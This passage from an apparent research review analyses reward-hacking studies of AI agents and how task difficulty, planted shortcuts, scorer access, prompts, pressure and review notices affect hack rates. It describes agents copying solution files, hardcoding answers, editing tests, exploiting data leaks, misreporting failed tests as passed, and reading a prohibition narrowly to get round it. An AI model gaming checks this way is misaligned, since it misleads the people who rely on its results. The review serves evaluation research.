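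### Comparisons between easy and hard tasks

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) moved the planted exploits from games to 89 realistic command-line tasks for agents. Each task has an extra folder containing the reference solution and the tests, with a note explaining that the files are for validating the benchmark. A program records any access to these files. Five AI models attempted every task once under each of five prompts, ranging from no warning to an explicit instruction not to read the folder.

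The researchers graded difficulty by how long successful runs took under the strictest prompt. The 40 easy tasks took up to 5 minutes on average, the 27 medium tasks took 5 to 15 minutes, and the 22 hard tasks took longer or were not solved by any model. In runs with a general warning not to exploit vulnerabilities, the average hacking rate across the five AI models was higher on harder tasks.

That average depends heavily on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced 52 of the 113 hacks under this prompt. Its hack rate was 59.8%, compared with 17.6% for the other four models combined (own calculation). A strong trend for Gemini alone could therefore produce much of the slope in the figure.

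Solving time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Two of the hard tasks, compiling a large program and training a text classifier, can take a long time even for an agent that knows what to do. Long tasks also give the agent more opportunity to open the folder, although most first hacks occurred in the first half of a run and half occurred in the first quarter.

Measuring difficulty under the strictest prompt was sensible, because hacked successes would otherwise make hard tasks look easy. It did not eliminate the problem, since Gemini still hacked 16.3% of its runs under that prompt. The researchers have released the traces of all 2,225 runs, and 89 tasks are enough to fit a meta-regression with difficulty and several other features, and to check whether the trend holds for each AI model separately.

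Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found a similar association in 20 tasks from large open-source projects. The agents could not obtain the answers, so Gui counted attempts to find them, which were concentrated on the hardest tasks. But Gui selected and described the tasks by how much their scores varied between runs, which is not the same as difficulty. Scores don't vary when every run fails a task or when every run solves it, so a regression on this measure could group the easiest tasks with the impossible ones.

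*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compares ordinary programming problems with problems that agents may be unable to pass honestly. All 154 problems come from the "hard" category of a programming benchmark. In 145 of them, the tests match the problem statement. The other nine are ambiguous because the tests reject some valid answers or contradict the statement. Agents can see and edit most of the tests.

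| Agent | Hacks on 145 unambiguous problems | Hacks on 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 (0.7%) | 4 (44.4%) |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 (2.1%) | 3 (33.3%) |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 (0.7%) | 2 (22.2%) |

(Counts are own calculations from the published percentages, combining hardcoded answers and modified tests.)

For Codex, the odds ratio is 115, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 1,200 (own calculation). Even the lower end is a large effect, and its direction is the same for all three agents. Difficulty is only part of the difference, though, because the tasks that block an honest solution also make hacking easier to justify. An agent that hardcodes one of several correct answers because a test arbitrarily rejects the others may be correcting a mistake in the test, which many developers would find acceptable.

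The labels can also depend on difficulty. On the unambiguous problems, Claude Code submitted a heuristic solution 20.7% of the time, such as one that searches small cases and returns a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify these solutions as misaligned but not as reward hacking, because they could be a best effort. If a judge counted them as hacks, Claude Code's hacking rate would rise from 2.1% to 22.8% (own calculation). Such incomplete solutions are probably more common on harder problems, so a definition of hacking that includes them could create a difficulty effect or make an existing one look larger.

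### Lower rates on a harder benchmark

The result that points the other way comes from Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*. They studied small AI models that learn to hack during training. The models first imitated solutions to arithmetic puzzles written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were hacks. They then went through reinforcement learning in an environment where tampering with the test earned full reward. Afterward, the researchers tested three of the models on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset:

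| Trained model | HumanEval hack rate | LeetCodeDataset hack rate | Odds ratio (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% | 0.54 |

Khalifa and colleagues divide confirmed hacks by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests, whereas the rest of this report divides by all attempts. Let *h* be the share of attempts that pass by hacking and *s* the share that pass in other ways. The published rate is then *h*/(*h* + *s*), and its odds are *h*/*s*.

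On harder problems, *s* should fall because fewer honest solutions pass. If hacking were as common and as successful as before, the published rate, *h*/*s*, would rise. Instead, it fell by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3, so successful hacks must have declined more sharply than other passing solutions. Using *s* as the denominator therefore makes the low rates on LeetCodeDataset more surprising.

Khalifa and colleagues suggest that hacks are harder to carry out on the harder benchmark, which is plausible. One HumanEval problem is to find the largest proper divisor of a number, but both visible tests use primes, so a function that always returns 1 passes. Such a simple trick is less likely to work when the expected outputs are longer or more varied. The calculation also excludes attempted hacks that fail the visible tests. In *EvilGenie*, some of Claude Code's hardcoded solutions failed even the visible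 tests. The models may therefore have tried to hack LeetCodeDataset problems as often as HumanEval problems but succeeded less.

The experiment did not test this explanation directly. It compared two benchmarks, which can differ in many ways besides difficulty, and taking more samples from each would not separate the effect of difficulty from those other differences. The models were also small and had learned to hack in an unusually direct way, so the result may not apply to leading models.

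### Difficulty of the honest solution and difficulty of the hack

The conflict largely disappears if difficulty is split into two parts, the work needed to solve the task honestly and the work needed to hack it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested the second part separately. The researchers kept Wordle the same, removed the bug, and varied how hard the answer file was to access across six levels. At the easiest level, the prompt included the file's location. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among decoys, with the key in another folder. Each model played 30 times per level.

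Hack rates fell steadily as the file became harder to find and use. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, however, hacked in every run when the prompt gave the location and in none at any other level. This sudden drop does not fit a constant odds ratio per level, and an ordinary logistic regression could not give a finite coefficient for it.

The studies fit together once both parts are taken into account:

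| Comparison | Honest solution | Hack | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, game levels | Harder | Unchanged | Higher for most models and games |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hidden file | Unchanged | Harder | Lower |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Harder | Unchanged | Never lower |
| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* | Harder | Similar | Higher |
| *EvilGenie*, ambiguous problems | Harder or impossible | Similar | Higher |
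| *Countdown-Code* | Harder | Probably harder | Lower |

A small calculation shows how the sign can reverse. Let *H* be the difficulty of the honest solution and *X* the difficulty of the hack, and suppose that

log-odds of a hack = *β*₀ + *aH* − *bX* + *u*

If *X* rises by an average of *d* units for each unit of *H* across the tasks, a regression that includes only *H* estimates *a* − *db* instead of *a*. For example, if *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.8 and *d* = 1, the estimated coefficient is −0.3. Each extra level of difficulty would then appear to multiply the odds of hacking by 0.74, even though making a task harder without changing its exploits would multiply them by 1.65 (own calculation).

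This explanation fits the existing results well, but no single experiment has tested it. The claim that hacks were harder in *Countdown-Code* was made after the results were known, and it has to explain only one contrary finding. A direct test would combine the five Wordle difficulty levels with the six ways of hiding the file, for 30 combinations. At ten runs each, that is 300 runs per model, and the software already supports both settings. If the explanation is right, hack rates should rise with game difficulty when the file is within reach, and stay near zero when the agent cannot find or decrypt it.

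An evaluator who wants to use difficulty in a meta-regression should record honest difficulty and hack difficulty separately, because a single rating combines them in unknown proportions. The evaluator could measure honest difficulty by the success rate on a version of the task with its known exploits removed, and hack difficulty by the success rate of an agent explicitly instructed to cheat.

### Repeated failure as a possible cause

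A harder task might lead to more hacking because failure makes an AI model more likely to cheat. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal signal of a task going badly. They had AI models write stories about everyday tasks that were going well or badly, with no examples of hacking, and compared the models' internal activations on the two kinds of story. The difference gives a direction in activation space that they call *task badness*.

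When Qwen3.6-27B worked on programming tasks with contradictory tests, this signal rose over the ten turns before a hack and stayed almost flat in runs without one. Directly reducing the signal by a moderate amount cut the hack rate on one task from 97% to 39%, and increasing it on another task raised the rate from 41% to 87%. After the moderate reduction, the model still recognized that the tests were impossible but kept trying honest fixes for longer. A stronger reduction eliminated hacking but also made the model report failed tests as passed.

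Because the researchers changed the signal within a task, this result is better evidence of a cause than a correlation across tasks would be. But these rates come from only two tasks and one AI model. Changing the signal in Gemma-4-31B in a different setting also suggested a causal link with intentional hacking. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that hacked, so failure alone did not determine what the model did.

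Vaid's experiments hint that an agent can turn to cheating without failing repeatedly itself. In teams of seven, no agents cheated when the record was empty, but 14% did when it showed six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test. The teammates' code contained no cheat to copy, so evidence that the honest approach did not work seems to have been enough to prompt cheating.

Repeated failure cannot explain every hack. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run, which may be too early for many honest attempts to have failed. Some agents probably open the folder while exploring and use what they find. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by counting failed attempts before each hack and checking whether early hacks are equally common on easy and hard tasks.

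### Difficulty changes as models improve

Difficulty also depends on the AI model, which complicates any comparison over time. In *EvilGenie*, the Anthropic reasoning models that solved more problems hacked less. Gabor and colleagues warn that hacking may have moved to harder tasks outside their fixed benchmark rather than declined.

The warning follows from a difficulty effect. Suppose the log-odds of a hack are −2 plus the task's difficulty minus the model's ability. A model with ability 0 then hacks tasks of difficulty 0 at a rate of 12%. A newer model with ability 2 hacks those tasks at a rate of only 1.8%, but it is just as likely as the older model to hack tasks that are equally hard for it, with a rate of 12% on tasks of difficulty 2 (own calculation).

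Later results are consistent with this. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* also ran four newer AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on *EvilGenie*, and each hacked at most 2% of 100 samples. On the command-line tasks with a general warning, the same models hacked 12% to 25% of the time. However, copying a solution from a folder is a different exploit from hardcoding test answers, so the gap does not prove that difficulty is responsible. The models also hacked 78% to 100% of problems on a benchmark whose tests are impossible to pass honestly.

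A developer comparing an old and a new model should therefore plot each model's hack rate on each task against its honest success rate on the same task with the exploits removed. If the new model hacks less even on tasks that both models solve equally often, its behavior has probably improved. If the difference appears only in the overall rate, the benchmark may have become easier for the new model, and the developer needs harder tasks.

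## Open-ended tasks, visible scorers and instructions

Besides difficulty, tasks differ in how much freedom they give the agent, whether it can see or change the scorer, whether there is an easy shortcut, and whether the instructions are vague or contradictory. Researchers have varied several of these features experimentally while keeping the tasks otherwise the same. For the other features, they have only compared tasks that happened to differ, so something else about those tasks could explain the differences in reward hacking rates.

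### Planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks

*BAITBENCH* shows how much a hack rate can depend on the choice of tasks. Each agent receives a table of synthetic data and writes code to predict one column. It can score its predictions on a public test set as often as it likes, and its goal is the best possible score. The researchers then compute the score on a hidden test set that lacks the shortcut. There are three families of tasks:

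- **Entity overlap.** Each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and each entity has its own offset that the other columns cannot predict. The public test set has the same entities as the training data, so an agent can look the offsets up. The hidden test set has new entities.
- **Near-duplicates.** Each public test row has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answer. The hidden test rows have none.
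- **No signal.** The labels are coin flips, so an agent can reliably beat 50% accuracy only by fitting the particular labels in the public test set.

Seven agents attempted every family at three data set sizes and under two prompts, with ten generated data sets for each combination, for a planned 180 runs per agent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each judged the same 1,258 runs across all agents, and the published rates average their verdicts.

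The overall hack rate was 57.1%. The rate was 82.5% for the entity-overlap family, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for no signal. The families have almost equal numbers of runs, so the overall rate is their mean, (82.5 + 72.5 + 16.3)/3 = 57.1. Removing the no-signal family would raise the overall rate to 77.5%, and adding a second family like it would lower the rate to 46.9%, with no change in any model's behavior (own calculation).

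The published 95% interval around 57.1% is ±2.6 points, which is reasonable for these three families. For a claim about planted shortcuts in general, the sample is the three families, and the standard error computed from their rates is 20.6 points (own calculation). The benchmark is therefore very weak evidence about the rate in a fourth family.

The families differ in more than the type of shortcut. The no-signal tasks have no honest way to improve the score, and their hack rate depends heavily on the judges' rules. Agents often used the test labels to choose between candidate models, but the judges were instructed to count this as hacking only if it affected the submitted solution. The judges also disagreed most on this family, with a hack rate of 11.7% when Claude was the judge and 21.0% when GPT-5.4 was.

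The high rate for entity overlap may include some runs that were sensible modeling under an unclear objective. Estimating an offset for each entity is standard statistical practice, and it would be the right approach if the same entities were going to appear again. The ordinary prompt asked for the lowest error and did not mention new entities. These runs still fit the judges' definition of hacking, which includes ordinary optimization toward a flawed score.

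### Data set size

*BAITBENCH*'s hack rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 52.7% with 10,000, then only to 47.9% with 100,000. The researchers suggest that more data make the honest signal easier to find. The way they generated the near-duplicate tasks supports this. With 100 rows, an honest agent has to estimate 50 coefficients from training data that contain only 20 distinct examples, each in four slightly different copies. With 100,000 rows, there are 20,000 distinct examples (own calculation).

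A small data set also lets an agent gain more without learning anything, by trying many candidate models and keeping the one that scores best. On a no-signal task, the best of 20 useless models would score about 71% with 20 public test rows and about 51% with 20,000 (own calculation). Hack rates did not follow the downward trend on the entity-overlap tasks, so the trend depends on the other two task families.

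### A prompt that stresses validity

In half of the runs, the prompt included an additional rule that a better score did not count if it depended on leaked data, duplicates, entity overlap or any other benchmark-specific shortcut, and that agents should report any suspected shortcut. The rule removes most of the ambiguity about the objective, but the hack rate fell by only 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.5).

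| Agent | Both prompts | Ordinary prompt | Validity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |

Much of the effect comes from GPT-5.4. The average reduction for the other six agents was about 3 points (own calculation). Kimi's low rate is misleading because Kimi recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. It hacked in 46.8% of the other 79.

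The researchers also compared runs by the same agent on the same data set under the two prompts. In 552 of these pairs, the judges agreed on the label of both runs. The label was the same under both prompts in 470 pairs, changed from hacked to honest in 55, and changed from honest to hacked in 27. The ratio 55/27 gives a conditional odds ratio of 2.0 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.2), while the totals for each prompt give a marginal odds ratio of only 1.2 (own calculations). The validity prompt therefore had a moderate effect where agents hacked some runs but not others, but many combinations of agent and task had hacking rates close to 0% or 100%. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, hacked at least 98% of its runs in both the entity-overlap and near-duplicate families.

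The prompt also affected how agents described their work. Among pairs with a hack under both prompts, the share in which the agent presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%. The share in which it called the shortcut invalid but still submitted it rose from 9.7% to 26.5%.

### Open-ended tasks

The evidence that open-ended tasks lead to more hacking is observational. In the 38-task experiment by Huang and colleagues, the 17 AI models hacked in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on narrowly specified ones. METR also found that o3 hacked far more on the open-ended problems of RE-Bench than on HCAST.

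These comparisons can't separate the effect of openness from the effects of other properties that tend to come with it. A direct experiment would give agents the same research question in two versions, one with a fixed evaluation procedure and one that lets the agent design its own. None of the studies discussed here ran this experiment.

*SpecBench* (2026) shows a related pattern in larger programming projects. It gives agents visible tests for single features and withholds tests that combine those features. The leading agents pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and withheld tests grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, or about 8 points for every doubling (own calculation). This is also an observed association. The gap is not a hack rate, because an honest programmer can write features that work separately but fail together, and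 this probably happens more often in large programs.

### Access to the scorer

It is easier to vary whether the agent can see or edit the scorer. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave existing programming problems tests that contradict the specification, so every pass counts as a hack. On problems from real software projects, it compared tests the agent could read and edit, tests the agent could only read, and hidden tests.

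Hiding the tests reduced the hack rate to nearly zero but also hurt performance on the original, solvable problems. The near-zero rate is largely due to the design, since an agent can hardly fit its code to a wrong answer it can't see. The experiment therefore shows that hiding the scorer removes the opportunity to hack, but not that it makes the agent less inclined to do so.

Making the tests read-only restored most of the honest performance. It prevented agents from editing the tests, but they could still write code for particular test inputs. Read-only tests helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which hacked mainly by editing tests. The effect of scorer access therefore depends on which exploits a model tends to use.

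Zhong and colleagues also tested the effect of feedback from the scorer. Allowing several submissions, with information about failed tests after each one, raised the average hack rate from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original problems from 80% to 83%. If feedback has a similarly small effect elsewhere, it can explain only a little of the difference between RE-Bench and HCAST.

### Available shortcuts

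An agent can only use a shortcut that it finds. In the Wordle experiment from the previous section, Roth and colleagues showed that hack rates fall as a solution file becomes harder to locate and read. That result is experimental but comes from a single game.

In their wider benchmark, some models also used one shortcut more often than another when both were available. In eight two-player games, one file revealed the opponent's private instructions, and another in the same folder let the agent insert text into what the opponent saw. Across 12 AI models, the average hack rate was 17.5% for reading the instructions and 3.8% for inserting text. Six models inserted text less often than they read the instructions, and the other six had equal rates for both (own count).

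The games were the same, so differences between them can't explain this gap. The models may have been less willing to interfere with an opponent, or they may have found that exploit harder to use.

A common shortcut in software benchmarks is to look up the correct fix for a known bug, which may be available online or in the project's history. Cursor ran the same coding tasks with its standard software and with a stricter version. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91.2% to 82.0% at maximum reasoning effort and from 88.9% to 80.7% at the next level down.

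A drop of 8 or 9 points in the pass rate may understate the share of runs that the model hacked. The model may have copied a fix for many tasks that it could also have solved honestly, and those tasks would not lower its score under the stricter setup. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also tests hardened environments. The next section discusses those tests and the benchmark's comparison of models.

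### Ambiguous instructions

Unlike most task features, an instruction shared by every task in a suite can't by itself explain why some tasks have higher hack rates than others. In the random-effects model, it changes the typical rate *μ*, and it changes the between-task standard deviation *τ* only if some tasks respond to it more than others. Two evaluations of the same model can therefore disagree because their instructions differ.

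Zhong and colleagues tested four prompts on programming problems whose tests contradicted the specification. The two loosest prompts told agents to implement the specification without modifying the tests, and one also told them to pass all the tests. GPT-5 and o3 hacked more than 85% of the time under both. The strictest prompt told agents to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the specification, and not to adapt their code to pass it. Under that prompt, GPT-5's hack rate was 1% and o3's was 33%.

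The effect was far smaller on problems from real software projects, where switching from a similarly loose prompt to a strict one reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. The odds ratio was 1.7, compared with at least 560 on the first set of problems (own calculations). Claude Opus 4.1's rate on the software projects fell from 55% to 50%. A prompt's effect on one benchmark may therefore differ from its effect on another.

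In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) found an even clearer effect on 20 small programming tasks of the same kind, each with one contradictory test among five. The prompt told agents to follow the specification, but it also told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

Five of the seven models hacked in 65% to 100% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. The researchers then added a short instruction to prioritize the specification and leave a contradictory test failing, with a note that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. No model hacked in any of the 280 runs with this instruction.

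They added this condition after the main experiment, so it is exploratory, and 80 of the 280 runs came from the two Claude models that had never hacked anyway. Still, chance cannot plausibly explain 0 hacks in the other 200 runs. The number of tasks is a more serious limit, because even if the instruction worked on all 20, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of similar tasks on which it would fail is 0% to 16% (own calculation).

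The added text also did three things at once: it established which requirement took priority, prohibited a particular response, and offered an honest way to finish. Testing every combination of these three parts would take eight prompts, or 160 runs per AI model on the same 20 tasks (own calculation).

Contradictory instructions also make the label "hack" less informative. In the original runs, Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict to the user in 70 of its 83 hacks, while Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in none of its 120. Both models changed their code to satisfy the wrong test, but a developer would probably find Kimi's behavior much less worrying. The ambiguous problems in *EvilGenie* raise the same difficulty, and their evidence is only observational.

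### Prohibitions and warnings

Telling an agent not to hack usually reduces hacking. In three of their text-based games, Roth and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. The first only stated the goal of winning, the second told agents to follow the rules, and the third explicitly prohibited hacking. They used three wordings of each, so the result is less likely to depend on one phrase. All five AI models hacked most with the first kind, less with the second and least with the third. If the prompts had no effect and there were no ties, the chance of that order in all five would be 1 in 7,776 (own calculation). Some hacking remained even under the explicit prohibition.

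The effect was larger when the prompt identified the shortcut. On the 89 command-line tasks from the previous section, Roth and colleagues gave agents increasingly specific warnings about a folder containing the solutions and tests. GPT-5.6 Sol hacked in 34.5% of its runs with no warning, 15.9% with a general warning, and 5.7% when the prompt mentioned a possible information leak. It never hacked when the prompt prohibited access to solution or test files. Evaluators can write such a specific prohibition only for exploits they already know about, so the result for the general warning is a better guide to how much a prompt will help against unknown exploits.

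The general warning seemed to have the opposite effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8%. However, the 12-point difference is compatible with chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 27 points (own calculation, treating the runs as independent). Comparing the published traces task by task would give a more precise estimate.

Specific prohibitions can also leave loopholes. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that an instruction not to read the files in the folder did not prohibit running them.

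The validity prompt in *BAITBENCH* had only a modest effect, which shows that even a prohibition that identifies the shortcut does not always work. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it did not lower the hack rate. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the rate was 55.6% without this request and 56.3% with it.

An earlier pilot had looked more promising, with cheating in 2 of 3 runs without an instruction to keep a log of experiments and in none of the 3 runs with it. If the instruction had no effect, chance alone would still put both cheating runs in the group without it 20% of the time (own calculation). The main benchmark required such a log in every run, and agents still hacked more than half the time.

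### Pressure and the prospect of review

Evidence on whether pressure increases reward hacking is mixed. Ozer and Nti told some agents that they had repeatedly failed and been criticized, and others that they faced shutdown. The three models that hacked in the main experiment did so at a rate of 68% with no pressure, 86% when told of repeated failure, and 67% when threatened with shutdown. The overall effect of pressure was not statistically significant after the planned correction for multiple tests, and the researchers separated the two kinds of pressure only afterward.

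In the games, Roth and colleagues found that promises of reward and threats of punishment or replacement made little difference to how often models hacked. Claude and Gemini hacked somewhat less under greater pressure. Neither study supports a general rule that threats increase hacking, although the result for repeated failure is consistent with the evidence in the previous section.

Ozer and Nti also told half of the agents that a human auditor would review every file change. The effect varied too much between models for an average to describe any of them well. The warning reduced Kimi K3's hacks from 57 of 60 runs to 26 of 60, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 97% to 75%. It had no clear effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen3.7-Plus, and Gemini 3.6 Flash hacked in every run either way.

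### Statements about what counts as success

Telling agents how the scorer works can also increase hacking. Vaid found that 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. That comparison is confounded because the first group worked alone and the second in teams. In a second test without this confound, where all agents could see a teammate's accepted cheat, removing the statement reduced cheating from 81 of 84 agents to 68 of 84. Every prompt in these experiments prohibited the hack.

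Ozer and Nti kept a similar acceptance statement in the prompt for the 280 runs that produced no hacks. Such a statement therefore does not necessarily cause hacking, at least when the prompt also explains what to do if a test contradicts the specification. The two studies used different models and tasks, so a direct test would need to add and remove both the acceptance statement and the explanation in the same experiment.

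Agents may also hack because they see no acceptable way to stop. Zhong and colleagues told agents they could end a run by flagging an error in the task for a human. On the contradictory software problems, this reduced GPT-5's hack rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Vaid's agents could also stop and explain the problem, but many still cheated.

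### Which effects have support from more than one study

The table lists the main features and the evidence for each. "Experiment" means that researchers changed the feature while keeping the tasks the same.

| Feature | Effect on hacking | Kind of evidence | Tasks | Replicated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More open-ended task | More | Observed | 38 research and programming tasks, plus METR's two suites | Same direction twice, but no experiment |
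| Larger data set | Less overall, but not with entity overlap | Experiment | 3 task families | No |
| Hidden or read-only tests | Less | Experiment | One set of software problems | No |
| Repeated feedback from the scorer | Slightly more | Experiment | One set of software problems | No |
| Shortcut easier to find | More | Experiment | 1 game | No |
| Clear priority for the specification | Less, by very different amounts | Experiment | 103 programming problems, a set of software problems and 20 small tasks | Yes, in two studies |
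| Warning or prohibition | Less for most models | Experiment | 3 games, 89 command-line tasks and 3 machine learning families | Yes, in three studies |
| Statement that passing work is accepted | More | Experiment | 14 programming problems in the cleaner test | Twice, in one study with one model |
| Option to stop and flag the task | Less for OpenAI models | Experiment | One set of software problems | No |
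| Threats or other pressure | Mixed | Experiment | 20 small tasks and 3 games | No consistent effect |
| Notice of human review | Less for two of five models that hacked | Experiment | 20 small tasks | No |

Only two effects have clear support from separate studies. Prohibiting hacking reduces it in most models, and so does giving instructions for handling conflicts between the tests and the specification. The direction of these effects is much better established than their size, which ranges from a few percentage points to nearly eliminating hacking. Evaluators should therefore publish the exact prompt with every hack rate and consider prompt changes as a possible explanation when two evaluations produce different results.

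## Comparing models that take the same tasks

Two models may have different hack rates only because they attempted different tasks. Giving both models the same tasks rules out that explanation and usually makes the comparison more precise. The result can still depend on which tasks are chosen, because each model may be more prone than the other to hack certain tasks.

### Simpson's paradox

Suppose model A hacks 10% of its runs on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones, while model B hacks 5% and 50%. Model A mostly attempted easy tasks and model B mostly attempted hard ones:

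| Invented data | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 of 90 (10%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| Model B | 1 of 20 (5%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |

Model B hacks less on both kinds of task, yet its pooled rate is almost three times as high. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, arises because hard tasks make up 80% of model B's runs but only 10% of model A's.

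The usual remedy is standardization, which applies the same mix of tasks to both models. With equal shares of easy and hard tasks, the rates are 35% for model A and 27.5% for model B. With model A's mix they are 15% and 9.5%, and with model B's mix they are 50% and 41%. Model B has the lower rate with all three mixes, but the gap ranges from 5.5 to 9 percentage points.

Models can end up with a task mix this uneven by accident. Some models crash or run out of time more often on long tasks, and an evaluator who discards those runs changes the mix for those models only. Public leaderboards also combine results that different teams submitted at different times. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyzes one such collection, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, in which only 9 of 54 models have results on all nine benchmarks.

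Standardizing by difficulty does not correct for other differences between tasks. Two tasks labeled "hard" can have very different scorers, so it is safer to compare the models task by task.

### Crossed effects and paired differences

The random-effects model from earlier sections extends to several models. For model *m* on task *i*,

log-odds of a hack = *μ* + *aₘ* + *bᵢ* + *cₘᵢ*

Here *aₘ* is the model effect, or how prone model *m* is to hacking in general, and *bᵢ* is the task effect, or how prone task *i* is to being hacked by any model. The interaction *cₘᵢ* is the remaining effect specific to model *m* on task *i*. The model and task effects are *crossed*, because every model can attempt every task. For a single model, the between-task variance *τ*² is the sum of the task variance *σ*²(*b*) and the interaction variance *σ*²(*c*).

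Subtracting the log-odds of model 2 from those of model 1 on the same task gives

(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + (*c*₁ᵢ − *c*₂ᵢ)

Taking the difference between the two models on each task cancels the task effect but not the interaction. With *k* tasks and a sampling variance of *v* for each model on each task, the squared standard error of the average difference is 2(*σ*²(*c*) + *v*)/*k*. If the two models had attempted different sets of *k* tasks, it would be 2(*σ*²(*b*) + *σ*²(*c*) + *v*)/*k*. Pairing therefore reduces the error most when models tend to hack the same tasks.

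Two models added to the invented data illustrate both cases. Model X is the original. Model Y hacks the same tasks somewhat less often. Model Z, the changed version from the discussion of regression checks, hacks task A often and task F less.

| Hacked runs out of 20 (invented data) | A | B | C | D | E | F | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 29.2% |
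| Model Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 20.8% |
| Model Z | 12 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 29.2% |

Model X's pooled rate is 8.3 points higher than model Y's. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated gives this difference a standard error of 22.4 points, too large for a useful comparison. Pairing the results by task gives differences of 0, 0, 5, 5, 30 and 10 points, and their average has a standard error of 4.6 points. For models X and Z, pairing reduces the standard error only from 20.4 to 15.5 points, because X's rate is 60 points higher than Z's on one of tasks A and F and 60 points lower on the other (own calculations).

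Even the paired comparison shows only that model X hacks more than model Y on these six tasks, not that it would hack more on similar new tasks. For similar tasks in general, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −3 to 20 points, which includes zero. For these six tasks alone, the interval reflects only the variation between runs and is 2 to 15 points (own calculations).

Measuring the interaction requires repeated runs of each task, as does measuring the variation between tasks. With one run per task, the average difference and its standard error are still usable, because the observed differences already include both the interaction and chance variation.

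The cancellation is exact only on the log-odds scale. Suppose one model's odds of hacking are half another's on every task, so there is no interaction. On tasks where the second model hacks 2%, 50% and 98% of the time, the first hacks 1%, 33% and 96% of the time, so the gaps are 1, 17 and 2 percentage points. A suite with many intermediate tasks would show a much larger percentage-point gap than one with mostly extreme tasks, even though the odds ratio is the same in both.

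### Thirteen models on one benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives 13 models the same tasks, tools and prompt. The four families of tasks involve processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged records. Each family has six steps, each of which has an honest solution. The shortcuts come from ordinary weaknesses in how evaluators set up such tasks. In one run, o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, but it copied them from a file of precomputed answers that the grader had left in a neighboring folder.

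The hack rates range from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Developers have since replaced these models, but the table remains a good example of how much a ranking can establish:

| Model | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% |
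| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% |
| o1 | 6.8% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% |

The published confidence intervals are about as wide as 275 observations per model would produce, which would be 240 single steps and 35 longer chains of steps. With that many observations, only the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, out of 12 gaps between neighbors in the ranking, exceeds two standard errors, and only narrowly (own calculations, treating the observations as independent). Kunvar Thaman, who created the benchmark, accordingly recommends comparing groups of models rather than exact positions.

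The gap between the two DeepSeek models is far too large to be due to chance. They share an architecture and pretraining data, but after pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's rate was 12 to 15 points higher in all four task families. Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association with reinforcement learning but not as a clean test, because the whole training process after pretraining differed.

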